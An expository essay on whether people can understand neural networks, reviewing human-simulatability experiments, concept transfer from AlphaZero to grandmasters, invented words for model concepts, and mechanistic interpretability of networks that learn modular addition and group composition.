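In *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*, Slack, Friedler and colleagues (2019) asked 1,000 people to run trained models by hand. They analysed the answers of the 930 who passed a check and said they had tried. Each person received a decision tree, a logistic regression (a weighted sum turned into a probability) and a neural network with three units in each hidden layer. For each model, they worked out whether the model's output was yes or no for a given input. Then they saw a slightly different input and had to give the new output, this time without blanks for the arithmetic.

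| Model | Correct on the original input | Correct on the changed input | Correct on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 77% | 77% | 64% |
| Logistic regression | 64% | 62% | 46% |
| Neural network | 60% | 54% | 36% |

Guessing would be right half the time on each question. People could therefore work out the network's output somewhat better than chance, but Slack and colleagues found no evidence that they could tell how a small change to the input would affect it.

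They also counted the operations that each model needed for each input. People took longer when a model needed more operations, and some spent over half an hour on a network. Decision trees were the only models for which accuracy clearly fell as the number of operations rose, although the paper's abstract describes the effect as general. An input that reaches an answer halfway down a tree needs fewer operations than one that goes to the bottom (17 versus 32 in one tree). The tree's description is the same for both inputs, so some of the drop in accuracy may come from the number of steps. For the other models, the counts covered a narrow range and didn't overlap, so nobody can tell from this experiment whether networks were harder because they needed more operations or because they were networks.

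The data was simple enough for all three kinds of model to classify the test examples perfectly. On those examples, a network gave the same answers as the decision tree trained on the same data, so a person who knew the tree could have used it as a shortcut to predict the network. The participants did badly with the network because they had only the long way of computing its answers. This supports the comment's emphasis on reducibility only if "reducible" means that people know the shortcut.

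Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, compared different kinds of complexity within one format. They wrote lists of if-then rules about which foods or medicines suited various aliens, so that participants couldn't rely on what they already knew. Participants used the rules to choose a recommendation, to check one, or to decide whether one would still be right after a change. They recruited 900 people online and analysed data from the 367 who got the practice questions right and stayed on task.

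Adding a newly defined concept slowed people the most, by about six seconds per answer. An extra line of rules added only about one second, and repeating the same conditions in more lines had no clear effect. None of these changes had a statistically significant effect on accuracy. Lage and colleagues think this is because they told participants to put accuracy first, so people took more time instead of making more mistakes.

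One of their results goes against the idea that compression always helps. People were 8 to 13 seconds faster with lists that repeated a concept's conditions in full each time than with lists that defined the concept once and then used its name. The invariance theorem suggests an explanation. Each named concept appeared only twice in a list, and the next question was about a different alien, so participants had to learn a new dictionary every time and had almost no chance to benefit from it. The result might well be different for a concept that people use for years.

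### When more detail makes people worse

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested whether seeing a model's inner workings helps people use it. Over four experiments, 3,800 participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with the help of a model that added up weighted features. The model used two features for some participants and eight for others. With each model, half the participants could see the weights and the other half saw only the predictions. All four groups saw the same predictions for almost every apartment.

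In the first two experiments, participants also had to guess what the model would predict. Those who saw the weights of the two-feature model guessed best, and those who saw the weights of the eight-feature model guessed worst, even though they had a complete and correct description of the model in only nine numbers. They did worse than people who saw no weights and had only their impression of the model's earlier predictions to go on. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues noticed this pattern only after the experiments, but it appeared in both.

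Seeing the weights also made people worse at catching a serious mistake. The model added $350,000 for every bathroom, so it priced an imaginary apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms far too high. The weights showed the reason for the mistake, but people who could see them stayed closer to the wrong price than people who couldn't. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the numbers had distracted participants from the apartment's unusual layout. When they added a note pointing out the layout in their last experiment, the difference between the groups almost disappeared.

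People may spend longer on an explanation without scrutinising it. In *Fool Me Once?* (2024), a study of AI advice on clinical cases, the average time per case rose from 36.0 seconds without an explanation to 43.1 seconds with one that combined text and images. But participants spent no more time on incorrect explanations than on correct ones.

### Larger networks

The largest networks that Slack and colleagues used took somewhat over 100 operations, about a billionth of what a large language model does for each token. That gap is too large to extrapolate across. Slack and colleagues think people must at least be able to do these tasks for a model to count as interpretable, but that standard is too strict for the same reason as Lipton's. The small experiments are more useful for showing which properties make an explanation hard to understand, such as unfamiliar concepts or too many variables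 to relate at once. These difficulties come from the reader's limits, so they should apply equally to an explanation of part of a large network.

*Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) tested people on 767 units from nine larger image networks, which had between 6.8 million and 89 million weights each. For each unit, participants saw pictures that activated it strongly and pictures that activated it weakly, then chose which of two new photographs would activate it more. More than 1,900 people gave over 130,000 answers.

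When the examples were real photographs, people were right about 80% of the time for all nine networks, where guessing would give 50%. Zimmermann and colleagues had hoped units in larger networks would be easier to predict, since a larger network has room to give each feature its own unit. They were no easier, and people did slightly worse on the newest designs than on GoogLeNet, the smallest and oldest network in the study. Training on 400 million images instead of one million didn't help either. But a typical unit was also about as hard to predict in a network with 13 times as many weights. The size of a network is therefore a poor guide to how hard its individual units are to predict, although a larger network has many more of them.

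The 80% accuracy overstates how easy the units are to understand. Each question paired one of the photographs in ImageNet that activated the unit most with one of those that activated it least. Accuracy dropped sharply when Zimmermann and colleagues used less extreme photographs, so many participants probably had only a rough idea of what the unit responded to.

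## Can people learn representations that make hard things easy?

Most people in these experiments had only minutes to get used to an unfamiliar system, but the comment is about people who have had time to study. A course in linear algebra doesn't enlarge anyone's working memory, so if it makes a problem easier, it must change what the person has to keep in mind. A good representation can do this by combining several items into one familiar unit, moving some of the work onto paper, or making a relation visible so that nobody has to work it out.

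### Roman and Arabic numerals

To multiply XXVIII by XVI, a person can multiply each symbol in the first number by each symbol in the second and collect the results:

```
XXVIII × X   =   CC L XXX
XXVIII × V   =   LL XXV VVV
XXVIII × I   =   XX V III
together         CC LLL XXXXXXX VVVVV III
regrouped        CCCC XXXX V III   =   CDXLVIII
```

Multiplying XXVIII by XVI symbol by symbol takes 18 small products and some regrouping. In Arabic numerals the problem is 28 × 16, which takes four products of single digits (6 × 8, 6 × 2, 1 × 8 and 1 × 2). These give the rows 168 and 280, which add up to 448.

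Jiajie Zhang and Donald Norman, in *A Representational Analysis of Numeration Systems* (1995), compared numerals by which information is on the paper and which a person has to remember. In an Arabic numeral, a digit's shape gives a value from 0 to 9 and its position gives the power of ten. Someone who lines up 168 and 280 in columns can add them without thinking about which digits are tens, because the layout shows it. In a Roman numeral, the power of ten is part of the symbol's shape, so the person has to remember that X times X is C and X times C is M. Position also makes size easier to see, because a longer Arabic whole number is always larger than a shorter one, whereas VIII is longer than X but smaller.

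Multiplying with Arabic numerals takes more learning because it requires memorising the multiplication table, which has 36 entries even without the products of 0 and 1. The Roman calculation above needs only three such facts (V × V, V × X and X × X). Roman numerals also make addition almost effortless, since adding XXVIII and XVI only requires combining their symbols and regrouping them. So a representation can make one task much easier without helping much with another.

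The saving is also smaller than the one for rule 90. A decimal digit takes at most five Roman symbols, as in VIIII, so even with new Roman symbols for very large numbers, multiplication would take at most 25 times as many small products as in Arabic numerals. The algebra that predicts rule 90 saves more and more work as the number of steps grows. Arabic numerals make a calculation manageable for a person, but they don't provide that kind of shortcut.

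With enough practice, people can calculate without paper by imagining an abacus. *The Effects of Long-term Abacus Training on Topological Properties* reports that people with abacus training scored higher than their peers on a mathematics test, and notes that experts in mental abacus calculation rely more on visual and spatial strategies and less on words.

### Remembering a chessboard

In *Perception in Chess* (1973), William Chase and Herbert Simon studied how familiar units help memory. They showed a master, a strong amateur and a beginner positions from real games for a few seconds, then asked them to rebuild each position from memory. The master put back far more pieces than the beginner. When Chase and Simon placed the pieces at random, the master's advantage disappeared, so he did not simply have a better memory.

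They proposed that the master saw familiar groups of pieces, such as a castled king behind its pawns, and remembered each group as a single item, or chunk. Players tended to put down several related pieces in quick succession and then pause, which supported this explanation. If a person can hold four items in memory and each is a group of four pieces, they can remember 16 pieces instead of four. Later studies with more players found that masters keep a small advantage even on random boards. This fits the same explanation, since a random board will contain a few familiar patterns by chance.

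*Resting-State Functional Connectivity in Mathematical Expertise* suggests that mathematicians also draw on stored chunks. It found stronger connections between frontal and deeper brain regions in mathematicians than in other people. The participants were resting in the scanner, so this is weak evidence about how mathematicians solve problems.

Chunking is a form of compression. It fails on random chess positions because they lack patterns to compress, just as a table without patterns has no short description. Chunking could help people understand a neural network only if the same patterns recur in the network and people see enough examples to recognise them.

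### Mathematicians in a brain scanner

Amoeba categories and chessboards are concrete, but the comment's examples, linear algebra and category theory, are abstract. In *Origins of the Brain Networks for Advanced Mathematics in Expert Mathematicians* (2016), Marie Amalric and Stanislas Dehaene tried to find out how people think about such abstract things. They scanned the brains of professional mathematicians and of academics of similar standing from non-mathematical fields while the participants judged whether spoken statements were true, false or meaningless. Some statements were about advanced algebra, analysis, geometry or topology, and others were about general knowledge.

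Amalric and Dehaene found that when the mathematicians thought about the mathematical statements, parts of their parietal, temporal and frontal lobes were more active than when they thought about the other statements. These areas were largely outside those that usually process language, and the result held for all four branches of mathematics. The mathematical statements did not produce this pattern in the other academics, who mostly could not follow them. In both groups, however, many of the same areas responded to written numerals and easy arithmetic.

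One of these areas is the intraparietal sulcus, the region that studies of basic number processing report most often, according to *The brain-structural correlates of mathematical expertise*. Amalric and Dehaene's results suggest that abstract mathematics builds on much older abilities to deal with number and space. If so, the hunter-gatherer in the comment already has the brain areas that a topologist uses. But people might find it harder to learn representations that have nothing to do with number or space.

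A brain area can be active in two tasks and do different things in each, so the overlap doesn't prove that topology and counting use the same process. *Brain-imaging evidence for compression of binary sound sequences in human memory* suggests that the process may apply to more than numbers. Its participants heard sequences of two sounds, without any numbers or shapes. The areas whose activity varied with the complexity of a sequence overlapped considerably with the areas for calculation. These areas may help people find short descriptions of many kinds of pattern. Neither study shows that anyone can become a mathematician, since mathematicians may have differed from other people before they began.

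### How children get the number seven

People could learn new concepts using brain areas they have always had, as an old computer can run a new program. In *The Origin of Concepts* (2009), the psychologist Susan Carey argued that this happens when children learn to count. Babies can track a few individual objects and tell roughly which of two large groups has more, but neither ability is enough to represent exactly seven.

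According to Carey, toddlers first learn "one, two, three, four" as a list of sounds, like a nursery rhyme. A child who can recite the list may still hand over a random number of toys when someone asks for two. She learns what "one" means, then "two" some months later, then "three". At some point she notices that each word in the list means one more than the word before it, and she applies this to all the words she can recite. The list works as a placeholder, giving her the words and their order before she knows what they mean.

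The psychologist Lance Rips and his colleagues objected that the child's evidence doesn't support this last step, because it is equally consistent with a system in which the words start again after some number, like the hours on a clock. She must already have some reason to prefer the ordinary numbers, and Carey has to explain where that reason came from. The philosopher Jerry Fodor objected more generally that if people learn a concept by forming a hypothesis and testing it, they need the concept to state the hypothesis, so they can't learn anything they couldn't already express.

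On Carey's view, the concepts people are born with don't limit what they can eventually understand, while on Fodor's, learning can only combine concepts people already have, though the combinations might be enough. In either case, a child takes many months to learn something that adults find obvious, even with adults around who already know it, whereas no person already knows the concepts that exist only inside a neural network.

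### Chess lessons from AlphaZero

The most direct test of whether people can learn a network's concepts comes from chess. AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo Zero, learned the game by playing against itself and became stronger than any person. In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022), McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues found that many of its internal representations correspond to human chess concepts, although it had never seen a human game. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues looked for concepts that people didn't have and tried to teach them to grandmasters.

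To choose a move, AlphaZero combines a neural network with a search through possible continuations. Schut and colleagues took positions where a stronger and a weaker version of AlphaZero preferred different moves, so that any concept involved was probably one it had learned late. For each position, they compared the continuation that AlphaZero preferred with several that it rejected. They then looked for a weighted sum of the network's activations, using as few activations as possible, that was at least as high at each step of the preferred continuation as in the rejected ones. They treated each such set of weights as a candidate concept. (They also looked for sums that stayed lower, for plans that prevent something.)

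Most candidates did not survive the next two steps:

- To test whether a concept was teachable, Schut and colleagues used an earlier version of AlphaZero as a student. They required that it agree with the final version on fewer than a fifth of the concept's example positions, then trained it on some examples and tested it on others. This stage eliminated 97.6% of the concepts.
- To test whether a concept was new, they tried to reconstruct it from patterns of activation in AlphaZero's own games and from those in grandmasters' games. They kept it only if AlphaZero's games always gave the better reconstruction. This eliminated 27.1% of the rest.

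Fewer than 2% of the candidate concepts passed both tests. A concept that passes the novelty test is less typical of games between grandmasters, but some grandmasters may still know it.

The four players who took part were Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave, according to the acknowledgements in Schut, Tomašev and colleagues' 2023 preprint, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*. Each player first tried to solve four puzzles for each of three or four concepts. They then saw AlphaZero's preferred continuations for the same puzzles, and finally tried new puzzles on the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were or which puzzles belonged together. A solution counted as correct if it was AlphaZero's move.

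| Player | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Altogether the players went from 25% correct to 47%. (The published gain for the fourth player, six percentage points, fits 7 of 16 better than 7 of 15, so one of these figures is probably a misprint.)

In a puzzle for one of the concepts the players were learning, a grandmaster moved a bishop straight to a good square. AlphaZero first moved the bishop to a different square, provoking Black to advance a pawn, and then retreated it to the grandmaster's square. The pawn's advance slightly exposes Black's king, so several moves later White can sacrifice the queen and still stand better. The same sacrifice loses if the pawn hasn't moved. Chess players have long known each of these ideas separately, but the grandmaster missed the combination.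 The grandmaster solved none of the four puzzles for this concept at first and two of the four new ones afterwards.

### What the grandmasters' gains show

The main weakness of the experiment is that Schut and colleagues describe no control group of players. They included a control for the student networks, which learned less from random positions in AlphaZero's games than from positions that shared a concept. A comparable group of grandmasters could have studied random AlphaZero positions for the same length of time. Without such a group, we can't tell whether the players learned particular concepts or just came to expect strange moves. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, though they think it is less likely with top players, who already look for unusual ideas.

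The numbers are also small. Scores rose on eight concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two. If rises and falls were equally likely, a split at least this uneven would happen about 11% of the time. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12, and call it statistically significant. That standard error looks too small, because thirteen whole-number gains with this average and this pattern of rises and falls must have a standard error of at least 0.3. The gain may still be real, but it is much less certain than Schut and colleagues report. They call the study only a proof of concept.

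In the preprint, Schut and colleagues describe a player who found AlphaZero's move in a puzzle about gaining space but rejected its move in a later puzzle on the same concept. Players often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their comments and then chose another. They may have understood the idea without trusting it enough to give up their usual principles. Schut and colleagues suspect that AlphaZero differs from people mostly in when it applies concepts and how much weight it gives them. If so, chess is a fairly easy case, because the players already knew most of the concepts.

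For the comment, the choice of participants is a bigger problem than the missing control group. The comment's standard excludes extremely rare geniuses, and these players rank in the top 0.004% of internationally ranked players. Schut and colleagues chose them because they expected that only experts at the frontier could learn such concepts from examples alone. The experiment is decent evidence that some people can learn the concepts, but it provides little evidence about what a good club player could learn.

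*AI Finds A Way* (2026) cites a 2023 study by Shin and colleagues, which found that human Go players have improved since AI systems surpassed them, partly by abandoning traditional strategies. These players had years to study the machines' games. But their improvement doesn't show how well they can predict a Go network, since a player can copy a strong opening without knowing why it is strong.

Warren and colleagues ran an experiment with non-experts and a control group, although the system participants had to learn was an equation for blood alcohol, not a neural network. According to *Beyond Proxy Metrics* (2026), participants studied examples and then predicted new cases. Those who saw explanations of what would have changed the result were right 63.6% of the time, compared with 61.4% for those who saw explanations of its causes and 59.0% for the control group. Explanations helped by only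 a few percentage points, even though a single formula covers every case.

### New words for machine concepts

The grandmasters learned from examples without a name for what they were learning. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, argue that people should invent names for such concepts. They assume that people and machines divide up the world differently. If researchers find a unit that responds to roughly what people call sentiment and label it "sentiment", they will tend to overlook the differences between the machine's concept and the human one. A new word would remind them that the concept is unfamiliar. It would also be short enough to combine with other words, as "house" does in "houseboat" and "courthouse".

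Hewitt and colleagues accept that people may be able to describe any machine concept in words they already have, but say the description could be long and cumbersome. Their title is therefore stronger than their argument, which is about convenience. Convenience matters to someone with a small working memory, but a new word is worth learning only if it saves more effort than it takes to learn. In the experiment with alien foods and medicines, defined terms slowed people down when they could use each one only twice. Hewitt and colleagues similarly say that a successful word must be general enough to be useful often and specific enough to be informative.

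Their experiments add a new word to a language model without changing the rest of the model. Inside a language model, each token has its own list of numbers, called an embedding. Hewitt and colleagues put an invented word into prompts, paired each prompt with a better and a worse response, and adjusted only that word's embedding until it favoured the better ones. They tried this with three words in Gemma, a language model from Google:

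- One word meant that the response should meet a requested length. Gemma never met the requested lengths in their test when they used ordinary English, and met them much more often with the new word.
- Another meant "give a varied response". When they asked Gemma to guess a number from 1 to 9, it nearly always chose 5 or 7, so its chance of hitting a randomly chosen target within 100 guesses was only about 20%. The new word raised this considerably.
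- The last meant "good by Gemma's own standards", which they trained on responses that Gemma had scored high or low. Responses to requests for extremely good answers in this sense got an average score of 3.8 out of 5 from Gemma, compared with 3.2 for requests for answers that were extremely not good.

The first two words convey human concepts to the machine, which helps people control it but not understand it. Only the third conveys one of the machine's concepts to people, and Hewitt and colleagues did not test whether people could learn it. They could have shown people examples of responses that Gemma scored highly and asked them to predict its scores for new ones.

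A follow-up gets a little closer to this. In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) trained new words for seven simple concepts, including flattery, short answers and wrong answers. On average, a new word moved a newer version of Gemma 92% of the way from its usual behaviour to the behaviour in the training examples. They then asked the model what each word meant, had another model summarise its replies, and put the summary into the prompt in place of the word. The summaries moved the model 83% of the way.

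The test measures how a description changes a model's behavior, not whether it explains the concept to a person. One word trained Gemma to give single-sentence answers, and Gemma offered "lack" as a synonym for it. Asking for "a lack answer" shortens Gemma's responses from an average of 42.9 sentences to 15.8. It also shortens responses from Gemini, another Google model, from a median of 37 sentences to 4. An English speaker would be unlikely to guess this meaning. Conversely, the training examples for another word simply used "like" more often than usual. A person could state that rule in a few words, but the model's description moved its behavior only 32% of the way.

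Even a description that works well can mislead a person. The one for wrong answers mentioned random characters, misspellings and an enthusiastic tone. It produced more wrongness than the training examples, but the word "wrong" suggests plausible mistakes, and someone who read the description would expect a different sort of answer. Researchers will have to test people to find out whether new words help them understand a model.

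### Could some concepts be closed to people?

Researchers chose the concepts in these experiments because they seemed learnable. Networks may contain other concepts that people couldn't learn however much they were taught. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) discuss mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to explain a network's behaviour by the causes inside it. They conjecture that people can, on the contrary, understand the algorithms a network learns when it generalises, meaning when it does well on inputs it wasn't trained on. They call this the Principle of Explanatory Optimism.

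They argue, in part, that a network can generalise only by picking up regularities in its training data, which come from regularities in the world. They define structure as compressibility, so a network that has learned structure has learned something with a shorter description than the raw observations. People have understood many natural regularities, and may be able to understand the ones a network learns too. This reasoning doesn't cover everything in a network, because networks also memorise. For example, there may be no short account of all the facts about balloons and clowns.

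But "compressible" only means that a description is shorter than the data. A description a thousand times shorter than a huge dataset can still be too long for anyone to learn. The description may also require someone to relate more variables at once than a person can. Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that mechanistic interpretability can't succeed unless the principle is true. Their argument gives researchers a reason to work as if the principle were true, but it isn't evidence that the principle is true.

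In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), the physicist David Deutsch argues that people are universal explainers, who can understand anything that can be understood. If the human brain is universal, as a computer with enough time and memory is, no alien or machine can think in a way that is impossible in principle for people. They might think faster or remember more, but people can make up for this with computers and written records.

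This argument depends on universality, which guarantees less than it appears to. Rule 110 is also universal, but knowing that doesn't help us estimate how long a given task would take. Carrying out a language model's computation by hand also isn't the same as understanding it. Deutsch would reply that explaining is also a kind of program, which a person can acquire and run as her own thinking. That may be true, but universality alone doesn't show it, since a person could also work through a simulation of an expert's brain, neuron by neuron, without gaining the expert's understanding.

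The philosopher Colin McGinn took the opposing view in *Can We Solve the Mind–Body Problem?* (1989). He called a mind cognitively closed to something if its ways of forming concepts can never lead it to grasp that thing. Monkeys, for example, seem to be closed to the concept of an electron. McGinn saw no reason to expect people to be the first animals without such limits. He argued that people are closed to whatever property of the brain explains consciousness, though the property itself might be quite ordinary. We know consciousness only through introspection and the brain only through observation, and he thought that neither could lead to a concept that connects them.

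Daniel Dennett objected that the comparison with monkeys is misleading, because monkeys can't understand even the questions about electrons, while people understand many questions that they can't yet answer. Understanding a question suggests that people may be able to understand its answer, but doesn't guarantee it.

Even if McGinn is right about consciousness, his reasons don't apply to neural networks. He thought people had no way of observing the link between the brain and consciousness, whereas researchers with access to a network can read every weight and activation, change any of them, and see what happens. Someone who believes people can never grasp a network's concepts would need a different argument, perhaps one based on the limit on how many variables a person can relate at once. But people routinely get around that limit by chunking or writing things down, and it would be hard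 to prove that no future notation could help them do so for a particular network.

### Learnable in a working life

Whether Deutsch or McGinn is right hardly matters for the comment, because its standard is what intelligent people can learn in the limited time they have. Even if people can understand anything, as Deutsch holds, a network could still take 10,000 years of study. McGinn's claim that some things are beyond human understanding could also be true without applying to any network.

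Suppose that explaining a certain network takes a million concepts, and that a person can learn each one in ten minutes. That is far quicker than a toddler learns "two", and probably quicker than the grandmasters learned from their puzzles. Learning them all would still take about 167,000 hours, and forty years of full-time work is only about 80,000, so nobody could learn the whole set even though each concept would be easy.

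A hundred people could divide the million concepts among themselves and learn them in about ten months. Programmers handle the Linux kernel this way, and it works when the parts are mostly independent. But a million concepts can form about 500 billion pairs. If the network's behaviour depended on a large share of these pairs, the team members would have to spend most of their time explaining concepts to one another, and might never combine what they knew into an explanation of the network.

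The time it takes to learn something isn't fixed, however. It took Newton and Leibniz to invent calculus, but ordinary students now learn it in a course, helped by better notation and centuries of teaching practice. The comment's standard is therefore easier to meet than it may seem, because an extremely rare genius can find the representation as long as other people can learn it afterwards. The AlphaZero experiment covers at most the first step, finding the representation. Four world-class players got better at using a few of the machine's ideas, but they have not yet turned what they learned into lessons for others.

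## What have linear algebra and related mathematics made clear?

Researchers already describe the insides of networks mainly in terms of linear algebra, one of the comment's examples. Linear algebra is the mathematics of vectors, which are lists of numbers, and many students learn it in their first year at university. The activations of a layer form a vector. If the layer has two units, we can draw the vector as an arrow on paper, with one activation giving the distance across and the other the distance up. A layer with 1,000 units needs 1,000 dimensions, which nobody can draw, but the arithmetic is the same.

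We take the dot product of two vectors by multiplying their matching entries and adding the results. For example, the dot product of (3, 4) and (0.6, 0.8) is 1.8 + 3.2 = 5. Because (0.6, 0.8) has length 1, this number is also a projection, the distance that (3, 4) extends in the direction of (0.6, 0.8). Perpendicular vectors have a dot product of zero. Each unit in a network starts by taking the dot product of its inputs and its weights, which in effect measures how far the previous layer's activations extend in one direction.

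### Directions and superposition

A network may therefore store information in directions. According to the linear representation hypothesis, each feature (a property of the input that the network encodes and uses) has its own direction in the space of activations. The further the activations extend in that direction, the more strongly the feature is present.

Suppose a layer has only two activations, which can be negative, and has to encode three features:

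```
                    activation 1    activation 2
legal text              0.87            0.50
recipe                 −0.87            0.50
football report         0.00           −1.00
```

Activation 2 rises equally for legal texts and recipes, which have nothing obvious in common, and falls for football reports. But each direction has a single meaning. To detect legal text, the next layer can take the dot product of the activations with (0.87, 0.50) and change negative results to zero. A legal text gives about 1, while a recipe and a football report both give about −0.5, which becomes zero.

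In this scheme, features interfere with each other when they occur together. If a contract contains a recipe, the two vectors add up to (0, 1), and the detectors for legal text and recipes each give only 0.5. If all three features are present, the vectors cancel and no detector responds. Storing more features than there are dimensions is called superposition, and it works well only if few of the features are present at once.

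The three arrows in the example are 120 degrees apart, but spaces with more dimensions can hold more directions that are nearly perpendicular. A space with 1,000 dimensions can hold at most 1,000 directions that are all exactly perpendicular to each other. A probability argument shows that it can hold at least 20,000 if every pair can be up to 12 degrees away from perpendicular. Directions this close to perpendicular interfere with each other only slightly.

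In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023), Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues looked for over 100 features in seven language models by training simple detectors that could each use only a few neurons. In early layers, they found features such as the phrase "social security" spread over several neurons, each of which also responded to many unrelated phrases. In middle layers, some neurons seemed to respond to only one thing, such as code written in Python.

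Gurnee and colleagues defined a feature as a property of the input that most people would recognise. This is a sensible start, but it meant that their search could not find features for which people have no concept. Their results show that networks contain many familiar features, but not how much of a network consists of unfamiliar ones.

### Addition on a circle

This kind of mathematics has had its most complete success on a small network. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add two numbers from 0 to 112 and give the remainder after division by 113. For example, 100 and 50 give 37. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs.

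They looked for a pattern with the Fourier transform, which rewrites a list of numbers as a sum of waves. The network has a vector for each of the 113 numbers, and taking the same entry from each vector, in order from 0 to 112, gives such a list. Waves of six frequencies made up nearly all of these lists, and later parts of the network used only five of those frequencies.

The network had learned to represent numbers as angles, as on a clock, where 5 hours after 9 o'clock is 2 o'clock. A smaller case, adding 3 and 5 and taking the remainder after division by 7, shows how this works. Each step around the circle is 360/7, or about 51.4 degrees, so 3 becomes 154.3 degrees and 5 becomes 257.1 degrees. Their sum is 411.4 degrees, a full turn plus 51.4 degrees, which is the angle for 1. This is correct, since 8 leaves remainder 1.

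The network stores an angle as its cosine and sine, so it can't simply add the two angles. Instead it uses identities from school trigonometry:

```
cos(3 steps) = −0.901        sin(3 steps) =  0.434
cos(5 steps) = −0.223        sin(5 steps) = −0.975

cos(8 steps) = (−0.901)(−0.223) − (0.434)(−0.975) = 0.62
sin(8 steps) = (0.434)(−0.223) + (−0.901)(−0.975) = 0.78
```

It then gives every possible answer c the score cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p). Here p is 7, a is 3 and b is 5. The whole number k is how many times the numbers from 0 to p wrap around the circle, which is once in this example. Another trigonometric identity lets the network compute the scores from the cosine and sine that it has just found:

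```
c          0       1       2       3       4       5       6
score     0.62    1.00    0.62   −0.22   −0.90   −0.90   −0.22
```

A cosine is largest when its angle is a whole number of turns, so the c with the highest score is the one that makes a + b − c a multiple of 7.

With 113 numbers on one circle, the right answer would score 1 and the answers on either side of it 0.998, so a tiny error could change the result. The real network adds up the scores for five values of k (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52). If all five counted equally, the right answer would score 5 and its neighbours about −2.

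Nanda and colleagues checked this account by ablation, which means removing or replacing parts of a network and measuring the effect. They measured it in loss, the quantity that training reduces, which is lower when the network is more confident of the right answers:

- Removing any one of the five frequencies from the network's output raised the loss significantly, but removing everything except the five frequencies lowered it by 70%.
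- The last hidden layer has 512 neurons, but the output depends almost entirely on ten directions in it, a cosine and a sine for each frequency. Without those directions, the network did worse than if it had given every answer the same probability.
- For 433 of the 512 neurons, a simple formula with a single frequency accounted for more than 85% of the variation in the neuron's activation. When they replaced all 433 with their formulas, the loss rose by only 3% and accuracy didn't change.

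The second half of the first test is especially convincing because it showed that the parts of the network left out of the explanation were making the network perform worse. A fairly good match to the network's output alone would have left open the possibility that the explanation missed part of the mechanism.

Nanda and colleagues also found that the circle mechanism began forming thousands of training passes before the network's answers to new pairs improved. The network quickly memorised its training pairs but kept failing on new ones until about the 10,000th pass through the training data, when it suddenly improved. Researchers call this delayed improvement grokking. Removing the five frequencies from earlier versions of the network increasingly harmed performance on the training pairs from about the 1,400th pass onwards. This test required knowing the final network's frequencies, and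 the researchers had no way to predict in advance when the improvement would come.

The whole analysis took a lot of manual work on a task with well-known mathematics, and it doesn't cover every network that learns to add. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) recounts earlier findings that different training settings can produce quite different mechanisms. Plain layered networks also used about half as many frequencies as there are numbers, far more than transformers did. The paper itself claims that a single, more abstract algorithm underlies networks that learn this task.

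### The right waves for multiplication

Rewriting Rule 90 in arithmetic modulo 2 made it easy to predict, and using a Fourier transform to describe the adding network as a combination of waves made it readable. Networks can also learn to multiply two numbers and give the remainder, but when researchers applied the same transform to those networks, they found every frequency. This suggested that the networks multiplied using a different and less interpretable algorithm.

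*The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) argues that the researchers had used the wrong waves. Apart from zero, every remainder after division by 7 is a power of 3:

```
power of 3        0    1    2    3    4    5
remainder         1    3    2    6    4    5
```

To multiply 2 by 6 modulo 7, we can write both numbers as powers of 3 and add the exponents. The exponents are 2 and 3, which add up to 5, and 3⁵ leaves remainder 5 when divided by 7, as does 2 × 6 = 12. A number's exponent is called its discrete logarithm, and it turns multiplication into addition. If we arrange the numbers around a circle in order of their exponents (1, 3, 2, 6, 4, 5), multiplying them all by the same number rotates the circle. In the paper's analysis of the multiplying networks using waves that follow this order, only a few frequencies remain and the neurons fall into clear groups.

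This is good evidence for the second half of the comment. The networks were as complex as before, and the only change was that people applied a piece of number theory that students can learn in an afternoon. It is also a reason to be careful when somebody reports that a network has no readable mechanism, because they may have tried only one kind of mathematics.

### Two explanations of one network

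The remainders under addition form a group, a set of operations that people can combine and undo. The 120 ways to rearrange five objects form another group, called S5. Researchers have trained small networks to take two rearrangements and output the single one that has the same effect as doing both in order.

Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, explained these networks with matrices. A matrix is a grid of numbers that turns one vector into another, for instance by rotating it. Mathematicians can assign a matrix to every element of a group so that multiplying two matrices has the same result as combining the two elements. They call this a representation of the group. (This is a narrower meaning than a notation or set of concepts, so "matrix representation" is clearer here.) The proposed algorithm has three steps:

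1. Look up the matrices for the inputs a and b.
2. Multiply them, which gives the matrix for the combined rearrangement.
3. For each possible answer c, multiply the result by the matrix that undoes c, and add up the numbers on the diagonal. This sum is highest when c is the right answer, because undoing it then leaves everything unchanged.

For addition with remainders, the matrices are rotations and the sum in the last step is 2cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p), so the circle algorithm is a special case of the matrix algorithm.

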